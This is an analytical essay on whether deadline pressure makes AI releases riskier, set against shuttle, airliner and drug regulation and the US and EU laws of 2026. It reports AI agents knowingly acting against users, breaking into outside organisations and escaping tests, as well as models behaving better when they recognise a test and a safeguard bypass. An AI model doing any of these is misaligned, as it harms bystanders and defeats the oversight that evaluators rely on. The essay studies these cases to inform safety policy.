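METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

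Most of that would explain why a model misbehaved. To find out whether hurry contributed, investigators would also need the project's records: the planned release date and every change to it, the tests planned and the tests run, the warnings staff received, and who decided to continue. GAO could show how far managers had cut the V-22's tests because the original plan was on record. The House committee's staff had Boeing's internal records on the 737 MAX, whereas METR was at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report.

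Researchers would also need the same records for models that caused no trouble, and the number of training runs and releases to turn the 44 incidents into a rate. The most useful comparison would be between releases tied to a fixed date, such as a developer conference, and releases without one. A conference date has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, so if the models released to meet one needed more corrections afterwards, haste would be a likely reason.

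## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Even with complete records, an investigator would have to decide how much of the lessons from shuttles, airliners and drugs applies to AI. Drug and aircraft companies have established ways of measuring safety, can recall their products, and need a regulator's permission to sell them. AI companies lack some or all of these things, which makes haste more dangerous, but they also have advantages, such as quick repairs and cheap tests, that make it less dangerous.

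### What counts as safe

Drug reviewers know where to look for most of the danger. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard measurements of liver damage and know what it is likely to lead to. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that nobody has comparable indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. Daniel Carpenter also led the studies that linked FDA deadlines to later safety problems. People can list some of the ways AI might cause a disaster but cannot put probabilities on them, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

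The lack of a measure makes haste more dangerous, because people who have not agreed on a limit in advance have to argue about it as the launch date approaches. The shuttle had no agreed temperature limit either, as the argument before Challenger's launch showed. But its engineers could at least compare records of temperature and O-ring damage, whereas AI developers may not know which variable matters.

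A dispute in June 2026 shows the difficulty. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

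Better measures may come only after regulation. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell also think the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, but this process took most of a century.

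Lawmakers have meanwhile decided which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while the European Union's threshold is a tenth of that. Only a handful of models exceed the higher threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Operations are easy to count, but their number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

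### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a drug, an AI model might be able to detect when it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use.

This weakens the 3/n rule for trials with no failures. Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no serious failure, but the model recognises a share d of them as tests and behaves better than it otherwise would. Only the remaining tests are informative, so

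highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − d))

With 10,000 tests and a model that recognises none of them, the true rate could be about 1 in 3,300. If the model recognises 90 per cent, it could be about 1 in 330. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit on the rate. The share of tests recognised, d, is hard to measure because a model can recognise a test without showing it.

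AI developers can partly make up for this by running thousands of copies of a model at once. If a developer ran a million tests and the model recognised 99 per cent of them as tests, 10,000 would still be informative. A week of testing can therefore produce far more evidence about a model than a week of a clinical trial produces about a drug.

Parallel tests of an AI model have to differ from one another, because a million runs of one scenario mostly show how the model handles that scenario. Parallel testing also cannot shorten events that happen in sequence. If an agent goes wrong only after a month's work on a project, finding the fault takes about a month, no matter how many copies are running.

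Developers can examine more than a model's behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell suggest studying its internal workings and observing it in realistic settings. These methods are harder to automate than a standard set of questions, so a company short of time would probably cut them first.

### One fault in every copy

Every 737 MAX had the same fault in MCAS, but airlines were flying only a few hundred of them. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 100 million people use a model once a day and a fault affects one use in a million. The fault would affect about 100 uses on the first day, whereas the MAX flew for well over a year before its first crash.

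An AI model's faults can appear in many places at once. This lets the company hear of minor faults within hours, but when a fault is dangerous, engineers have no time to learn from one accident before the next. Aircraft angle-of-attack sensors do not all fail on the same day, but an attacker who finds a way round a model's safeguards can use it whenever and as often as they like.

Identical copies should also make evidence easier to pool. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. AI loses some of this advantage when customers retrain a model or build it into different software, since an incident with one version may be weak evidence about another.

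A company can fix a fault in every copy of an AI model at once if the model runs on computers it controls. But MCAS was software too, and Boeing's fix was not ready when the second aircraft crashed. Writing a fix is often quick, but showing that it is safe takes longer. AI companies can update a model in hours partly because they do not need outside approval. A company that updates a model without repeating the tests makes the same mistake Boeing made when it strengthened MCAS.

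Withdrawing a hosted model is also easier than grounding an aircraft. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing both models for all customers, because it saw no other way to comply. It had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Nobody can take back an AI model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy. Theft of the weights could have the same effect. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with failed drugs, which sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will seize and use them. Researchers are working on ways to make published models harder to alter for harmful purposes, but how well these will work is an open question. A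 company can usually take back a rushed hosted release, so the case for careful checks in advance is much stronger for published weights.

### People who never chose the product

Patients who take a new drug accept some risk in the hope of a benefit, but the companies that AI agents broke into in 2026 had made no such choice. One was Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models also breached real organisations during security tests. Someone had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet.

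A company that harms strangers may lose fewer customers than one that harms its own users, so it has less commercial incentive to be careful. Haste has harmed bystanders before, as when children who received Cutter's polio vaccine passed the virus to relatives and neighbours.

Both sets of break-ins also happened during testing, before any release, so a regulator who controlled only sales could not have prevented them. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether officials should also have to approve large training runs, later changes to a model and the operation of big data centres. Drug companies already need the FDA's permission before they test a new drug on people. The harder problem is that hospitals and funding bodies can see a drug company's tests, while an AI company can run its tests in private.

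### Disasters that teach nothing

Earlier industries became safer largely because people survived accidents and studied them. Drug safety crises helped lead the United States to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell note that the most severe AI risks may create conditions that are hard to escape, so learning from experience would fail where it matters most. They also warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

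In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares present models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if designed or operated badly, but expects that the best comparison may soon be nuclear materials. On this view, the lessons from aviation are useful now but will become less so.

Carpenter and Ezell, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, caution that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rules, and that any such scenario should include how people would respond. The incidents of 2026 also suggest that some lessons can be learned without a catastrophe, since OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring after failures that did limited damage. The danger is greatest for harms that come without a smaller warning, and nobody knows how many of AI's possible harms are of that kind.

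### Early warning and help from AI

A company can get some of those smaller warnings by releasing a model gradually, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the first 30,000 users will encounter it.

Gradual release works best for faults that show up in ordinary use. A small group of trusted customers is unlikely to discover what a determined attacker would. The company also has to study the results before it expands access, and the drug industry has a poor record of doing such follow-up work. According to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite, companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish these studies quickly.

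AI might also do some of the safety work. Amodei expects it to replace some slow and expensive steps in drug testing, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic or choosing a dose. If AI sped up safety research on AI models as much as it sped up development, faster progress would be much less worrying. In the earlier example with 20 steps, doubling the speed of progress left the total risk at about 8.3 per cent, but doubling the speed of safety research as well would lower it to about 6.3 per cent.

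This depends on companies using the extra capacity for safety. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists automated research as one of four dangers that developers should test for, because it could speed up the other three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. AI testing also has a problem that drug testing does not, because a model used to check another may have the same flaw, particularly if the same company trained both in similar ways.

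### What regulators can stop

By late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required companies to get approval for their most capable AI models, as both do for aircraft designs and drugs.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Main duties | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines, but no power to block a release |
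| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; one independent audit | Fines, but no power to block a release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; most duties start in January 2028 | Similar, with an independent audit every year | Fines, but no power to block a release |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks | Fines; can order changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

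The three state laws rely on disclosure. A published framework could restrain haste, because managers who dropped a test near a launch date would be breaking a public commitment. But National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that companies have 30 days to deal with material updates to their frameworks, so a launch may go ahead first.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require annual audits. New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Industry representatives objected to the Illinois requirement because auditors would have no national standards to work from (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million,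 or 0.6 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the audit duty begins. The AI Now Institute's criticism that rich technology companies treat fines as a budget item seems apt. By contrast, a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA loses all its sales of the drug.

The European law is stronger, but its powers mostly apply after a model is on sale. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the EU's AI Office can demand that a company reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw or recall the model. It can also begin with talks, in which the company may offer commitments that the European Commission then makes binding. The Commission says technical discussions with companies are its first choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports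 that in September a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

The EU's closest equivalent to approval is a requirement to check certain high-risk uses of AI against set standards beforehand. Lawmakers have postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

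The order against Fable 5 showed that the US federal government can use its powers over exports to stop a model even without an approval law. Several bills in Congress would create a more regular process. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

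Under these time limits, a model could return to use when an order expired, whereas a drug stays off the market if the FDA's reviewers miss their deadline. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe to fly. This emergency power can deal with a known danger, but it does little about a company that has released a model after too little testing.

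The AI proposal closest to drug approval is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill had not become law by late 2026.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

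Calls for such an agency grew in 2023, when the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that it should create an FDA-like regime for AI. That year the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments could require a licence to release the most capable models, in a passage that the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* reproduces. They noted that licences were already common in air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing.

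Carpenter and Ezell define the idea more exactly as approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. The testing requirement and the regulator's power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Companies run the tests properly because they cannot sell without the results, and they stay honest because they will need approval for their next product too. The system also needs a clearly defined product, known companies, good tests and some way to detect anyone who evades the rules.

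They think AI currently meets these conditions poorly. Besides the lack of risk measures, they are most concerned about enforcement. Small or foreign laboratories could develop models undetected, and businesses that adapt someone else's model may lack the expertise and access to test it. American agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI. But training a leading model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres may be able to detect it. Oversight will also be easier if costs keep the number of developers small.

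Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval would work for AI, but they stress that they have not proved it cannot. In 1906 American officials could only remove bad drugs from sale, and they gained the power to refuse approval decades later. European drug regulators also became stricter over time, although many would have expected competition to lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments can start with lighter rules and learn from them, but accept that this may be too slow if the worst risks arrive early.

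*Certified Safe* (2024) takes these doubts into account but still recommends seriously considering an approval process for the most capable models, after governments have taken several preparatory steps. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. This shows that officials can assess such software, but each device has a narrow medical purpose. The precedent is therefore weak for a model that can write code, give advice and act on its own.

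Amodei proposes using the FAA as a model for AI regulation. Independent specialists would test the most capable AI systems, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that there are not yet enough experienced evaluators to do this. To help prevent abuse, it suggests that the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. The FAA and FDA have no such restriction, which would make officials dependent on evaluators whom the developers choose and possibly pay.

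Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to protect its lead. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was narrower than its framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to halt a model, and could do so only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

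Many opponents of AI approval reject the comparison with drugs because of the FDA's record. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* repeats the argument that officials fear new technology they do not understand and demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves. The same concern prompted the FDA's review deadlines. But it is harder to estimate what people lose by waiting for a better AI model than by waiting for a drug, because the model's benefits and dangers are both so uncertain.

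The Cato Institute raises a different objection, that governments will use the power to punish companies they dislike. But it considers the handling of Fable 5 worse in some ways than formal licensing, because the FDA at least has to follow an established process and base its decisions on specific risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandatory disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

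The case for requiring approval seems strongest for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model, and weakest for small updates to hosted models. An approval agency would also need enough staff, because too few reviewers working to a deadline could recreate the rush that Carpenter believes he found at the FDA.

### Organisations and accident rates

Accident rates from the older industries do not carry over to AI. NASA lost two shuttles, one to a faulty joint and one to falling foam, and neither fault has a counterpart in software. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be, since a training run, a public release and a minor update are all possible units, and a company may make many updates for each release. For the same reasons, the earlier estimates of how much hurrying raises the hazard per step cannot be used to predict anything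 about AI.

Findings about organisations are a better guide, because people at AI companies also answer to managers, compete with rivals and work towards launch dates. The foam that fell from NASA's shuttles and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests have nothing physical in common, but in both cases people resumed work before they knew what had happened.

Some people already apply methods from the older industries to AI. METR's call for independent investigations resembles air crash investigation, and Krasnovsky has used Rasmussen's model to look for drift in software systems. Critics of an FDA for AI mostly object to giving officials a veto, so they could accept many of these methods. Without a new law, a company could set its limits before a launch date is near, separate the people who judge safety from those who answer for sales, and finish investigating one incident before the next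 release.

The organisational lessons may fit less well as AI agents take over more of the work. Agents do not get tired, so findings about long shifts do not apply to them directly. But OpenAI attributed its agents' behaviour partly to training that rewarded persistence, which may have had an effect similar to pressure from a manager. Human supervisors can still be overloaded, especially if agents produce work faster than anyone can check it.
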